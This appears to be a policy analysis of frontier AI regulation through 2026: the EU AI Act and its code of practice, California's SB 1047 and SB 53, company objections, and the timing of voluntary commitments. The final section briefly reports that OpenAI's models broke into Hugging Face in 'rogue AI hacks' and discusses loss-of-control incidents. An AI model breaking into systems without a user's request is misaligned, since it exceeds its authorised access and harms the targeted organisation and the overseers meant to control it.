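The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses one. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

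The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it over about nine months, with comments from companies, campaigners and researchers, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, developers agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, get outside evaluations in many cases, and report serious incidents. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, while a company that refuses must show compliance some other way.

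Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code. Signing it differs from making a promise to the White House because the law applies whether or not a company signs. The code offers a cheaper and more predictable way to satisfy a regulator, so a company might sign a fairly demanding one rather than argue with officials about every duty separately.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had accepted similar ideas in Seoul, where it promised a safety framework, which it later published. But a regulator could check compliance with the European code, which may have put Meta off. Refusing the code did not exempt Meta from the law, so the refusal does not prove that it meant to neglect its duties. Its lawyers may have thought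 that Meta could satisfy the Act with less than the code demanded, or that the drafters had exceeded their mandate.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. If safety measures were simply the ones that developers found most burdensome, xAI should have refused that chapter first. Copyright may have been the larger expense, because it affects what data a company can train on and exposes it to lawsuits. xAI published its overdue safety framework in August 2025, the month that the European duties began. The law may have achieved what the promise had not, although criticism of Grok 4 was also mounting that summer.

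### Telling principle from cost

Opponents of SB 1047 made three arguments that deserve an answer on their merits. A company worried only about cost would make the same arguments, so an opposition letter is little evidence of a company's motive. The company's response to a law that meets its objection is better evidence.

The argument that standards were premature had support well beyond the companies that opposed the bill. Anthropic thought the bill was probably worthwhile, but it agreed that methods for reducing risk were often closer to research problems than to established practice, and it preferred flexible rules for that reason. A company with this concern should accept a law that prescribes no technical standard, and should want governments to develop better standards. OpenAI did endorse a federal bill to put the US institute on a firmer footing. But Anthropic was the only frontier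 developer to register support for SB 53, which leaves the content of safety plans to developers. By September 2026, six companies were promising to hire auditors although there were still no agreed standards, so immature standards evidently do not rule out every kind of audit commitment.

OpenAI's objection to a patchwork of state rules is also reasonable, since a company would rather not run two procedures. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A developer that objects only to state regulation should support a federal law with comparable duties and penalties. OpenAI's 2024 letter endorsed three federal bills, on the institute, research resources and education, but as the letter described them, none would have imposed such duties on OpenAI. Company positions on the FRONTIER Act, the federal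 bill introduced in 2026, are a better test of whether developers object only to state regulation, particularly if its sponsors try to strengthen its penalties. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules on incident reporting, which removes part of the conflict.

The objection about open models is the hardest to dismiss as just a complaint about cost. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they supported the aim of responsible development but feared harm to the open-source community. None of them was trying to protect a closed frontier model from regulation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar argument in a letter from the committee's Democrats and added that companies might withhold models from California. SB 1047 exempted copies outside a developer's control from the shutdown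 duty. But a developer still had to consider the harm that other people's modified versions might cause, and no developer can supervise everyone who downloads its model.

Harm to open models was a real difficulty for Meta, which gave away its leading models, as well as a commercial one. If Meta would have supported the bill with an exemption for open models, its stated reason for opposing it was probably the true one. Harm to open models is a weaker explanation for opposition from Google and OpenAI, which kept their best models closed.

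Companies have not published their internal estimates of compliance costs, which would settle much of this. The next best evidence is a company's consistent record across several bills. Anthropic has the clearest record, since it asked for specific changes, became more supportive when it got some of them, and then backed a milder law.

### Voluntary signatures while laws were pending

If companies make voluntary commitments because of the threat of regulation, they should sign more readily when a binding rule is close, especially when signing could affect that rule.

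| Voluntary text | Binding rules at the time | Could signing affect them? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | EU Act in negotiation, licensing bills in Congress | Perhaps their content |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | EU Act in final negotiations, US order with reporting duties signed three days earlier | Very little |
| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | On the same day, California's Senate passed SB 1047 and EU governments gave the AI Act final approval | Little in Europe, perhaps some in California |
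| US testing memoranda, 29 August 2024 | SB 1047 passed its final vote the same day | Yes, because Newsom had yet to decide |
| No new joint text in 2025 | SB 53 pending from January to September | |
| US testing agreements, May 2026 | White House considering pre-clearance | Yes |
| Review framework, August 2026 | FRONTIER Act in Congress | Yes |
| Accord, September 2026 | FRONTIER Act in committee, national regulator under discussion | Yes |

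Every voluntary text in the table coincided with a pending or possible rule, but this is weaker evidence of a link than it appears. The EU Act was in preparation from April 2021 until the summer of 2024, so any text signed in those years would have coincided with it. Those years include no period without a pending rule for comparison.

The memoranda of August 2024 are the most suggestive evidence that developers signed voluntary agreements to help defeat a bill, though that motive can hardly explain Anthropic's signature. OpenAI told Wiener on 21 August that federal agencies should handle these risks, and its agreement with one of them was announced eight days later. Anthropic's agreement was part of the same announcement, but Anthropic had just told the governor that SB 1047 was probably worth having. Both companies had also accepted testing in Britain before the final vote in California.

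Events in 2025 are evidence against a simple version of the claim that regulatory threat leads developers to make commitments. Developers signed no new joint promise to the US government that year, although a state bill was pending for most of it and European duties took effect. Companies may make promises to whichever government is threatening them, and the federal threat had receded under President Trump. But that would not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving the US and UK institutes deeper access that year, when neither government seemed likely to pass a law. The dates therefore support regulatory threat as an explanation for the public texts of 2026 much better than for testing.

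### The laws in late 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, it did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Wiener now calls that a mistake. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting without a user's request if that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so it might well have required a report of the break-in.

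Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incidents. Illinois went further in 2026 with the first state law to require outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Industry had removed that requirement in California about a year earlier.

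California is reconsidering measures it earlier left out. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) describes new laws that create a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and, from 2029, a register of them, though neither requires developers to be audited. On 18 September, eleven days before the White House accord, Newsom ordered officials to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown. By early December, the state's attorney general and a state senator had proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The federal government opposes this approach, and a Justice Department task force has targeted California's AI laws.

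The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws have asked developers for another voluntary agreement, to slow frontier development under independent verification. They said it should not replace legislation, but that companies could act on it at once. California's emergency office must begin publishing anonymised summaries of reported incidents on 1 January 2027.
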